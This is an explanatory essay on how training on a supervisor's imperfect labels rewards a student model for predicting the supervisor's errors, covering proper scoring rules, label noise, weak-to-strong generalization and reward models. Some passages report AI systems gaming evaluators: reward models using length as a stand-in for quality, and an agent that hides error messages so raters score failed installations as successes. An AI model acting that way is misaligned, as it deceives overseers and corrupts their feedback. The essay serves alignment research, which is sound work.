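# Why minimizing loss on a supervisor's labels rewards predicting the supervisor

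## Training a student on imperfect labels

Supervised learning is the standard way to teach a machine-learning model a task from examples. Each example pairs an input with a label giving the answer the model should produce, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. The source of the labels is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. The supervisor may be a paid annotator, a doctor reading scans or, increasingly, another model. Supervisors make mistakes, though textbooks usually treat their labels as correct. These mistakes matter most in AI safety, where researchers want to train models on tasks that people judge badly. What does a student learn to do when some of its labels are wrong?

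The mechanics already settle part of this. A student is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the supervisor's label on that input, and $f(x; w)$ for the student's output when its parameters are $w$. A loss $\ell(f(x; w), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the label, and training tries to make its average over $N$ examples small:

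$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step it computes the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

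The correct answer, $y^*$, does not appear in these formulas. It affects training only to the extent that $y$ happens to equal it.

Suppose a school wants to automate the marking of history answers as right or wrong, and trains a student model on 1,000 answers marked by one experienced grader. The grader reads the 800 short answers carefully and marks them all correctly, but finds long answers tiring and passes all 200 of them. Of these, 120 deserve to pass and 80 do not. The training file contains only the answers and their marks, so nothing in it shows which marks the grader gave carefully. It records the grader's judgments, which are correct for 920 of the 1,000 answers.

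Human marks on real essays do tend to rise with length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) compared human marks on 1,000 essays by American school students with the marks that 18 open-weight language models gave the same essays. The rank correlation between mark and length was 0.73 for the humans and, at the median, 0.42 for the models. A rule based only on word count and fitted to 100 human-marked essays agreed with the human markers better than any of the models did when working from the scoring guide alone (0.688 against 0.604 for the best model, where 1 is perfect agreement). Longer essays may be better, and the study has no independent measure of quality, so these results don't show that the human markers were wrong. Either way, a student model trained on such marks could lower its loss considerably by counting words.

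A similar problem arises with chatbots, whose developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses annotators will choose as better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, which can lead reward models to use length as a stand-in for quality. Even consistent labels can be inaccurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a gender-prediction task on which the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate on the training set. A student that gave every correct answer would have failed to match nearly half of its training labels.

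### Two students that fit the same labels

Training on the grader's labels could produce two kinds of student. A *supervisor-predicting student* outputs what the supervisor would say. A *truth-tracking student* outputs its best estimate of the correct answer, even where the supervisor would err. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call their versions of these the "human simulator" and the "direct translator". The direct translator gets its name from translating the model's own representation of the situation into human terms.

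A student that predicts the grader perfectly and a student that is never wrong about history give identical outputs on the 920 answers that the grader marked correctly. They differ on the 80 bad long answers that the grader marked "right". The first student outputs "right" for these, and the second outputs "wrong". If the loss is the number of disagreements with the grader's labels, the first student's loss is 0 and the second's is 80. If the grader had marked those 80 answers correctly too, both students would output "wrong" for them and have a loss of 0.

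Testing the student on held-out data won't catch the problem, because the same supervisor labeled that data. If it contains the same mix of answers as the training data, the student that predicts the supervisor scores 100% and the student that tracks the truth scores 92%, so the developer ships the wrong one.

A real truth-tracking student also makes mistakes of its own, since the definition requires only its best estimate, and these add to its loss on answers where the grader was right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports the value that the answering system considers most probable. They prove that in suitable environments truthful and honest answers coincide once the system is capable enough. For weaker students they can differ, and then some of the gap between a truth-tracking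 student's answers and its labels comes from the student's own errors.

### Three questions about one training run

It is tempting to go straight from the tally of 0 against 80 to a prediction about what trained models will do. That runs together three questions:

- Which function has the lowest loss?
- Which function does training find?
- How does that function behave on inputs the supervisor cannot judge?

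The argument that training rewards predicting the supervisor is about which student gets the lowest loss. That depends on the labels and the loss function, so one can work it out without knowing anything about the network. For the losses in common use, the student with the lowest expected loss outputs the supervisor's label distribution, meaning the probability of each label the supervisor might give for that input.

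Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for an AI system that answers questions and receives feedback from an evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" system is an evaluation simulator, their term for a student that predicts its supervisor, whether or not the supervisor is human. They define "robustly capable" as acting optimally under every change to the environment, so the theorem applies only to systems that have already reached the optimum. It doesn't establish whether a given training run will get there.

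The result of training depends on much more than the loss. Gradient descent starts from particular parameters, takes a finite number of steps on a finite set of examples, and can only reach functions that the network is able to express. In the school example, a student that has already read a great deal of history might quickly learn to judge whether an answer is correct and never learn the exception for long answers. Or it might learn the exception early, because length is so easy to compute. Comparing their losses shows which of these students fits the labels better, but not which behavior is learned first or where training stops. When the supervisor makes no mistakes on the training data, a student that judges correctness and one that predicts the supervisor fit the labels equally well, and as Christiano and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find.

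The student's behaviour is even harder to determine on inputs the supervisor cannot judge reliably. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. If every training label is right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal, and they differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. Their second theorem generalizes this. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems *may* produce the evaluation simulator. This conclusion, which establishes a risk without quantifying it, is much weaker than the one they draw from learnable mistakes.

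*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two alternatives to human labels on hard tasks. One was to train on easy tasks that have good labels, and the other was to use no labels at all. In one test, a language model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. Performance fell even though the character's opinion carried no information about the answer. No method tested was reliable on any of the paper's three challenges. The datasets were deliberately hard, so the results are better evidence that the methods can fail than of how often they would.

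The three questions are easy to confuse in writing about AI risk. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that the best predictive explanation of human answers includes their systematic errors. As a claim about lowest loss, that is close to what the mathematics supports. The same passage warns that a system which "perfectly" learns and maximizes the rewards people assign would kill them, but using the word "perfectly" presupposes an answer to the question of what training finds. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake, which is to see a student outperform its supervisor and conclude that the loss never favoured copying the supervisor. That doesn't follow, because the student may have stopped short of the optimum.

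### A small model in place of the human

It is hard to study students that surpass their supervisors on tasks no human can judge, because nobody has the ground truth needed to score the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead used tasks with known answers and had a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth, though it still made many mistakes because of its size. They then had it label new examples and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels. To estimate the best performance the larger model could reach, they also fine-tuned it on ground truth. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the large student does better on ground truth than the small supervisor that labelled its training data.

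They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{truth-trained student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 70%, and the same large model trained on ground truth gets 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained on ground truth, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, 1 if it matched the model trained on ground truth, and −0.25 if it got 55%.

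PGR does not measure how much a student copies its supervisor. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor in this example gets 40 wrong and the student gets 30 wrong. The student might have repeated 30 of the supervisor's mistakes, fixed the other 10 and made no new ones, or it might have repeated only 10, fixed 30 and made 20 new ones. PGR is 0.5 in both cases, although the student agrees with its supervisor on 90 questions in the first case and 50 in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the student's answers to the questions the supervisor got wrong.

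PGR makes the argument about lowest loss testable. If the input alone determines the supervisor's answer, a student that predicts the supervisor perfectly has exactly the supervisor's accuracy, so its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues also say that with infinite data, plain training on the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. In their experiments PGR was nearly always positive, so those students had not reached the lowest possible loss.

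They also give two reasons why a high PGR between two models may overstate how well a student would do with human supervisors. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, having learned from so much human text, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than a large model copies the mistakes of a small one, which it has had little practice predicting. Second, the large model's pretraining data already contained examples of people doing many of the test tasks well, which could make the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

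Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a supervisor of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas at production scale, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Several of the agents' methods don't minimize loss on the supervisor's labels. One of them estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies from example to example and trains the student on corrected labels. A high PGR from a method like that isn't evidence against the argument that minimizing loss on the supervisor's labels rewards predicting the supervisor, because the student is trained on different labels.

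In plain training, if a supervisor's mistakes are predictable from the input, minimizing loss on its labels rewards a student for predicting the supervisor, mistakes included. Such a student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only through inductive bias (a preference for some functions over others that fit the labels equally well), underfitting (failing to fit the labels as closely as possible) or early stopping (ending training before the fit is complete).

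The second sentence does not follow from the first, and it needs testing. Most existing explanations of weak-to-strong generalization roughly fit it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual ones: a student with more capacity than its supervisor, heavier or different regularization (a penalty or constraint that discourages some solutions), or stopping training before the student learns the supervisor's errors. The paper then tests whether the student can still outperform its supervisor without any of these. Its first test case is a linear regression in which student and supervisor choose from the same set of functions by the same rule, with no penalty and with training run to exact convergence.

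## Why the lowest loss goes to the supervisor's label distribution

The mathematics behind this claim comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster announces a probability of rain, the day turns out wet or dry, and a formula called a scoring rule converts the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier in 1950 as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

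Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her penalty is 1 minus the probability she gave to what happened. If she announces a probability $p$ of rain, she expects a penalty of $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$. This falls as $p$ rises, so she does best by announcing 100%, which she doesn't believe. If the penalty is instead the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, she expects $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, her actual belief.

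In general, let $q$ be the true distribution of the outcome, $p$ the forecast and $\ell(p, y)$ the penalty when outcome $y$ occurs. The rule is *proper* if, for every $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\ell(q, y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\ell(p, y)]$$

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. The logarithmic penalty is strictly proper. The zero-one penalty, which checks only whether the forecaster's most probable outcome occurred, is proper but not strictly so, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out. Under it, forecasts of 70% and 99% rain get the same penalty. The tally of 0 against 80 disagreements in the school example used a zero-one penalty.

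*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) says that under a proper scoring rule, "honesty is the best policy". The rule rewards honest probabilities for whatever event the scorer records. Suppose a weather office scores rain forecasts against a gauge that freezes on cold days and then shows no rain. On a cold, wet morning, a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance gets a bad score. To get a good one, she has to announce the probability that the gauge will show rain, which is close to 0. In supervised learning, the recorded event is the supervisor's label.

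### Splitting the loss in two

Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the supervisor's label distribution and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the student gives to label $y$ on input $x$. Most classifiers and language models train on the logarithmic penalty, which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy. On a given input its expected value is $-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \ln q$ splits this into two parts:

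$$-\sum_y q \ln p \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y q \ln q}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q \ln \frac{q}{p}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the supervisor is on this input. It does not contain $p$, so no change to the student can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's forecast is from the label distribution. It is never negative, which follows from the inequality $\ln t \le t - 1$, where the two sides are equal only at $t = 1$. Summing over the labels that the supervisor might give,

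$$-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q \ln \frac{p}{q} \;\le\; \sum_y q \left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right) = \sum_y p - \sum_y q \;\le\; 0$$

The divergence is therefore zero only if $p = q$ for every label. The lowest expected loss is $H(q)$, and the student reaches it by outputting the label distribution $q$. Any loss above that is the student's *excess loss*, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ averaged over inputs from the training distribution.

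For numerical labels, developers often use squared error. Let $\mu$ be the average label that the supervisor would give to $x$, and $f$ the student's output. Writing $y - f$ as $(y - \mu) + (\mu - f)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(y - f)^2] = \mathbb{E}\,[(y - \mu)^2] + (\mu - f)^2$$

because the cross term, $2(\mu - f)\,\mathbb{E}[y - \mu]$, is zero. The student controls only the last part, and it disappears when $f = \mu$. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10, but it is long, and graders give it 7 half the time and 8 half the time. A student that outputs 7.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. A student that outputs 6 has one of 2.5. Squared error recovers the mean of the labels and nothing else about their distribution, but for yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0 the mean is the probability of "yes", so the minimum coincides with that of cross-entropy.

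### What it costs to be right

The excess loss of a truth-tracking student depends on its confidence. With two possible answers, let $r$ be the probability that the supervisor's label is correct, and let the student give the true answer a probability $c$. Its excess loss is

$$r \ln \frac{r}{c} + (1 - r) \ln \frac{1 - r}{1 - c}$$

If $c = 1$ and the supervisor can err, this loss is infinite. A fair comparison therefore has to let the truth-tracking student use $c < 1$.

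Consider a supervisor that answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of them it is right 95% of the time. The other 20% have some recognizable feature, such as great length, and on these it is wrong 90% of the time. A student that outputs the label distribution gives the true answer 95% on ordinary questions and 10% on the recognizable ones. Its loss is the average entropy of the labels, in nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms; a coin flip has 0.693):

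$$0.8 \times 0.199 + 0.2 \times 0.325 \approx 0.224$$

Now take a student that identifies the true answer to every question and always gives it the same probability $c$. The supervisor's labels match the truth on $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 78\%$ of questions, so this student's loss is $-0.78 \ln c - 0.22 \ln(1 - c)$. The loss is lowest at $c = 0.78$, where it is about 0.527 nats per label. That is about 0.303 nats more than the loss of the student that predicts the supervisor, even though that student ranks the wrong answer first on a fifth of the questions. About 70% of the difference comes from the recognizable questions.

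Part of that excess loss comes from using one confidence level everywhere. A more flexible truth-tracking student could give the true answer 95% probability on ordinary questions and 51% on the recognizable ones. It would still rank every true answer first, and its excess loss would fall to about 0.077. On these labels, any student that always ranks the true answer first has an excess loss of at least about 0.074.

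The size of the loss penalty depends on how well the student can tell which questions belong to the troublesome 20%. If nothing in the input marked them, the label distribution would be 78% to 22% on every question, and the student with a constant confidence of 78% would already have the lowest possible loss. The supervisor's errors on recognizable questions are predictable, and the post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives predictable errors as one reason a model might learn to predict humans instead of answering honestly.

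### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label is a single answer. If the supervisor's answers vary, because several graders share the work or one grader is inconsistent, each hard label is a random draw from $q$, and the derivation above still applies. If the supervisor is itself a model, the student's best output depends on how the developer chooses the labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 60%. If the developer samples labels from the supervisor, 60% of them will be "yes" on average, and the student minimizes its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 60%. If the developer always records the supervisor's top answer, every label is "yes", and the best probability is 100%.

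With soft labels, the training target is a distribution, such as the supervising model's 60% and 40%, or the share of ten annotators who chose each answer. If the 60/40 target replaces $q$ in the decomposition, the loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60% and 40%. Soft labels preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, which is lost when only the top answer is recorded. They can't supply knowledge the supervisor lacks, and when the supervisor is confidently wrong, the soft label puts high probability on the wrong answer.

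Developers sometimes soften labels with label smoothing, which mixes the labels with an even spread over all $m$ possible answers, so that the target becomes $(1-\epsilon)q + \epsilon/m$. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that this smoothed target is then the unique optimum. In the example, smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes the best probability for the true answer from 95% to 90.5% on ordinary questions and from 10% to 14% on the recognizable ones, where the false answer still gets 86%.

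The same reasoning applies to supervisors that write text. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Shao and colleagues show that a student that matches the supervisor's distribution for each next token also matches its distribution over whole texts. At the minimum loss, a student trained on a supervisor's written answers reproduces the supervisor's wording and factual mistakes as often as the supervisor does.

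### Comparisons between two answers

To predict which of two responses, $a$ and $b$, a rater will pick, a chatbot developer's reward model gives each one a score $s$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{rater picks } a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(a) - s(b))}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is cross-entropy on a yes-or-no label that records which response the rater preferred. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a neural-network reward model converges to the raters' choice probabilities as comparisons accumulate. The theorem requires that those probabilities vary smoothly with the input and that training comes close enough to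 the global minimum.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 73% of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ in favor of the longer response. Sun and colleagues describe when scores would recover true quality instead. They assume each rater compares the responses' true values plus a personal bias for each response, and they require the difference between the two biases to be an independent draw from a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero. A preference for length that most raters share breaks this condition because it pushes their choices in one direction.

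Raters may also see too little to judge well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and a rater who sees a log without errors thinks it 90% likely that the installation worked. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model scores a hidden failure 0.9 above a visible failure and the same as a real success. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the reward model learns how good each outcome looks to the rater, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They assume that raters choose by a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their beliefs, which they concede is false in practice but regard as optimistic.

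Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, because the choices depend on something missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users gain 1 unit from other content, and 20% gain 10 units from information about the grant. The grant information brings an average benefit of 2 units and the other content 0.8, yet raters prefer the other content in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives, so it ranks the other content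 first. Least-squares regression on the users' actual gains would converge to the average benefit and rank the grant information first, because it predicts gains rather than choices.

### Clean probabilities do not come back

It is natural to hope that a good loss and enough data would let the student recover the probabilities it would have learned from clean labels. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that a strictly proper loss won't do this. In their setup, the supervisor mislabels input $x$ with a probability $\omega(x)$ that can vary from input to input, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. They also require mistakes to be rare enough that the correct answer remains the likeliest label. With two possible answers, which puts $\omega(x)$ below one half, a clean probability $g$ becomes

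$$q = (1 - 2\omega)\,g + \omega$$

If $\omega = 0.2$, a clean probability of 90% becomes 74%, and certainty becomes 80%. A strictly proper loss is minimized at $q$, and Olmin and Lindsten show that $q$ has higher average entropy than $g$, so the two differ. They also show that $q$ is not calibrated against the truth, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often the answers are correct. When they flipped 20% of the labels for a small neural network, its accuracy on clean test data fell only from 0.992 to 0.984, but it became visibly less certain. The questions that the supervisor gets wrong 90% of the time fall outside this setup, but as the paper observes, a guarantee that fails for simple noise also fails in general.

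*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives a formula for two answers that covers unequal error rates:

$$P(\text{label} = i \mid x) = (1 - e_0 - e_1)\,P(\text{truth} = i \mid x) + e_i$$

Here $e_1$ is the probability that the supervisor labels a true 0 as 1, and $e_0$ is the probability that it labels a true 1 as 0. The factor in front measures how much the label depends on the truth. The school grader passes every long answer, so with "right" coded as 1, $e_1 = 1$ and $e_0 = 0$ for those answers. The factor is then zero, and the label distribution does not depend on the truth. On the recognizable questions in the example, both error rates are 0.9 and the factor is $-0.8$, so the more likely an answer is to be true, the less likely the supervisor is to give it. When the factor is positive and the two error rates are equal, the more likely answer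 is still the more likely label, which is why predictions can remain accurate despite considerable label noise.

### Changing the loss function

Would another loss do better? By definition, every strictly proper loss has its minimum at the distribution of the event it scores, so replacing one with another leaves the optimum at the supervisor's label distribution. The two-part split is general as well. Waghmare and Ziegel write the expected penalty of any scoring rule as an entropy that the forecast cannot affect plus a divergence, and for a strictly proper rule the divergence is zero only at $p = q$. (With well-behaved rules it is a Bregman divergence, the tool with which Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connect a student's advantage over its supervisor to misfit.)

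What does change is the cost of each departure from the optimum. For the 80/20 example, the expected losses are as follows.

| Student's output | Cross-entropy (nats) | Squared error | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's label distribution | 0.224 | 0.056 | on 80% of questions |
| True answer at 95%, or 51% on recognizable questions | 0.301 | 0.090 | always |
| True answer at 78% | 0.527 | 0.172 | always |
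| Both answers at 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | never (tie) |
| True answer at 99% | 1.021 | 0.216 | always |

The label distribution has the lowest loss in both columns, but the columns rank the last two students differently. Cross-entropy penalizes a confident truth-tracking student so heavily that a student with no knowledge does better, while under squared error the truth-tracking student does better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in how losses rank imperfect forecasts persist even with unlimited data.

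Strictly proper losses with the same optimum can still produce different students in practice, because trained students are imperfect. Shao and colleagues consider a case with 100 possible answers in which label smoothing should bring the top probability down from 100% to about 90%. A student that ignores the smoothing and still predicts 100% has an infinite cross-entropy. Under the spherical score, a strictly proper rule that uses the angle between the forecast and the true distribution, the same student's expected score is 0.9010, against 0.9011 at the optimum, so correcting the mistake would barely improve the score. The same researchers fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 52,000 demonstrations and found that replacing cross-entropy with other strictly proper losses could substantially improve the generated text.

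Some losses are designed to withstand wrong labels. A loss is symmetric if, for any forecast, the penalties for all possible labels add up to the same constant. The penalty that led the forecaster in the rain example to announce 100% has this property, and doubling it gives what machine-learning researchers call mean absolute error. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates the main result about symmetric losses: if labeling mistakes are random and spread evenly across answers, then with infinite data a classifier that is optimal on the corrupted labels is also optimal on clean ones. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss of this kind is strictly proper.

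None of this helps the truth-tracking student in the 80/20 example. With two possible answers, mean absolute error is lowest when the student puts 100% on the supervisor's more likely label, which is the false answer on the recognizable questions. The undoubled penalty averages 0.06 for this student and 0.22 for one that always puts 100% on the truth. Another option is to build a rule for labels with a known bias, as *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) does, but someone has to supply the bias.

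### What the optimum assumes

The derivation concerns expected loss, an average over unlimited labels. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard argument that a model fitted with a strictly proper scoring rule approaches the true distribution of the data as the sample grows. When the data are a supervisor's labels, that distribution is the supervisor's label distribution. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) makes the corresponding point that, with more examples, the average cross-entropy on noisy labels converges to a biased estimate of the loss on clean ones, so collecting more labels from the same supervisor doesn't remove the bias. On a finite training set, a student that doesn't predict the label distribution can have the lowest loss. If each input appears once with one hard label, a sufficiently flexible student can bring its training loss close to zero by memorizing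 every label, including the supervisor's accidental mistakes.

The student must also be able to express the label distribution. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a simple case where it can't. Inputs labeled 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs labeled 1 between −1 and 3, with equal numbers of each. The probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, so even its best fit misses the steps, and its predicted probabilities don't match the label frequencies.

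Training also has to reach the minimum, which Sun and colleagues call unrealistic to expect of a neural network. Olmin and Lindsten saw the difference this makes when they trained networks on images of handwritten digits with up to half the labels at risk of corruption. Networks trained from scratch with mean absolute error got stuck in local minima and kept a high accuracy on clean test images. When the researchers started instead from networks that had already fitted the noisy labels under cross-entropy, mean absolute error fell lower and the apparent robustness to label noise largely vanished.

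A student can be perfectly calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its output probabilities would reduce a strictly proper loss. The student that gives every true answer 78% can meet this condition. If the recognizable questions are equally common among those whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no", then the supervisor agrees with 78% of the student's top answers, which matches the student's confidence. Replacing 78% with any other number would therefore raise its loss. To close the remaining gap of 0.303 nats, the student has to learn to treat the recognizable questions differently.

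To reach the lowest loss, the student needs to match the supervisor's label distribution only on inputs that occur in training. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem with the condition "almost surely", which means that the student's outputs may be anything on inputs that have zero probability in training. Rare inputs affect the loss in proportion to their frequency. If the recognizable questions made up 0.2% of the training data instead of 20%, predicting the label distribution would still give the lowest loss, but the loss of the best constant-confidence truth-tracking student would be only about 0.005 nats per label higher.

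## Random and predictable errors

A student that matches its supervisor's label distribution doesn't always repeat the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor gets some kind of question right 70% of the time, the student assigns the right answer a probability of 70%. A developer who takes the student's most probable answer then gets the right one every time. If the supervisor gets that kind of question right only 40% of the time, the same procedure produces the wrong answer every time.

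### The one-half threshold

The formula for a supervisor with unequal error rates still holds when those rates vary from input to input, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show. Let $g(x)$ be the clean probability of "yes", $r_1(x)$ the probability that the supervisor labels a true "yes" as "no", and $r_0(x)$ the probability of the reverse mistake. The probability of a "yes" label is then

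$$q(x) = (1 - r_1(x))\,g(x) + r_0(x)\,(1 - g(x))$$

Often the input determines the true answer, so $g(x)$ is either 1 or 0. If the true answer is "yes", the formula reduces to $q(x) = 1 - r_1(x)$, which is above one half exactly when $r_1(x)$ is below one half. If the true answer is "no", it reduces to $q(x) = r_0(x)$, which is below one half exactly when $r_0(x)$ is. So the most likely label is the true one wherever the supervisor errs less than half the time on that kind of input, however much the error rate varies below that threshold.

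When the input doesn't settle the true answer, as when a short list of symptoms fits two diseases, the student's top answer can differ from the more likely truth even if both of the supervisor's error rates are below one half. Suppose "yes" is true in 60% of such cases, and the supervisor mislabels 40% of the true "yes" cases but never mislabels a "no". Then only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the labels are "yes", so the student's top answer is "no". Menon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming, like Olmin and Lindsten, that on any given input the supervisor is equally likely to mislabel a true "yes" and a true "no". If that shared error rate, $\omega(x)$, is below one half, the probability that the label is "yes" falls on the same side of one half as the probability that "yes" is true.

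Menon and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect training. A classifier's excess error is how much more often it disagrees with the labels than the best possible classifier would. Its excess error on clean labels is at most $1/(1 - 2\omega_{\max})$ times its excess error on the noisy labels, where $\omega_{\max}$ is the supervisor's highest error rate on any input. That multiplier is 5 if the highest rate is 40%, and 50 if it is 49%. The guarantee can therefore be weak even if the supervisor's error rate is below 50% on every input. The result also assumes that the student can represent any function.

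The protection covers only the most likely label. Suppose a developer wants to block any program that has more than a 10% chance of containing a security flaw, and the supervisor who labels programs as flawed or sound errs on 10% of short programs and 40% of long ones. A short program with a 15% chance of a flaw gets a "flawed" label 22% of the time, and a long program with a 5% chance gets one 41% of the time. A student that matches these label probabilities therefore rates the safer program as more dangerous. Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off of $t$ on the true probability corresponds to a cut-off of $t + \omega(x)(1 - 2t)$ on the label probability, where $\omega(x)$ is the supervisor's error rate on input $x$. Here that is 18% for short programs and 42% for long ones. Unless $t$ is one half, the developer has to know the supervisor's error rate on each input to set the second cut-off.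 Menon and colleagues also prove that the ranking stays the same under some patterns of error, such as when the supervisor errs most where the truth is most uncertain.

When there are more than two possible answers, a supervisor can be wrong most of the time and still give the right answer more often than any other. If it errs with probability $\delta$ and spreads its errors evenly over the $K - 1$ wrong answers, each wrong answer gets $\delta/(K-1)$ of the labels. The right answer gets $1 - \delta$, which is the largest share as long as $\delta < (K-1)/K$. With ten possible answers, the limit is an error rate of 90%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that suitable neural networks approach the best possible accuracy below this limit, given unlimited data. If all the errors go to a single wrong answer, the limit drops to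 50%.

### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose two supervisors each get 70% of a set of true-or-false history questions right. One makes careless mistakes on a random 30% of the questions. The other has an answer key with "true" and "false" swapped for every question about the Tudors, and those make up 30% of the set.

The student that best fits the careless supervisor's labels gives the true answer a probability of 70% on every question. Its top answer is always right, so it scores 100%. The student that best fits the misinformed supervisor's labels is completely confident in every label, including the wrong ones about the Tudors, and scores 70%. If the same model would get every question right after training on ground truth, the PGR is 1 with the careless supervisor and 0 with the misinformed one.

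Only the misinformed supervisor's errors penalize a truth-tracking student, which must assign the true answers about the Tudors a probability above 50%. With a probability just above 50%, its loss is about $\ln 2$ on each of those questions, or 0.21 nats per label averaged over the whole set, while a student that copies the answer key has a loss of zero.

These are extreme cases. A supervisor can spread the same number of errors in many other ways:

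| Where the supervisor errs | Supervisor's accuracy | Best-fitting student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time on every question | 70% | 100% | 1 |
| 45% of the time on a recognizable two-thirds | 70% | 100% | 1 |
| Always, on a recognizable 30% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 60% of the time on a recognizable half | 70% | 50% | −0.67 |

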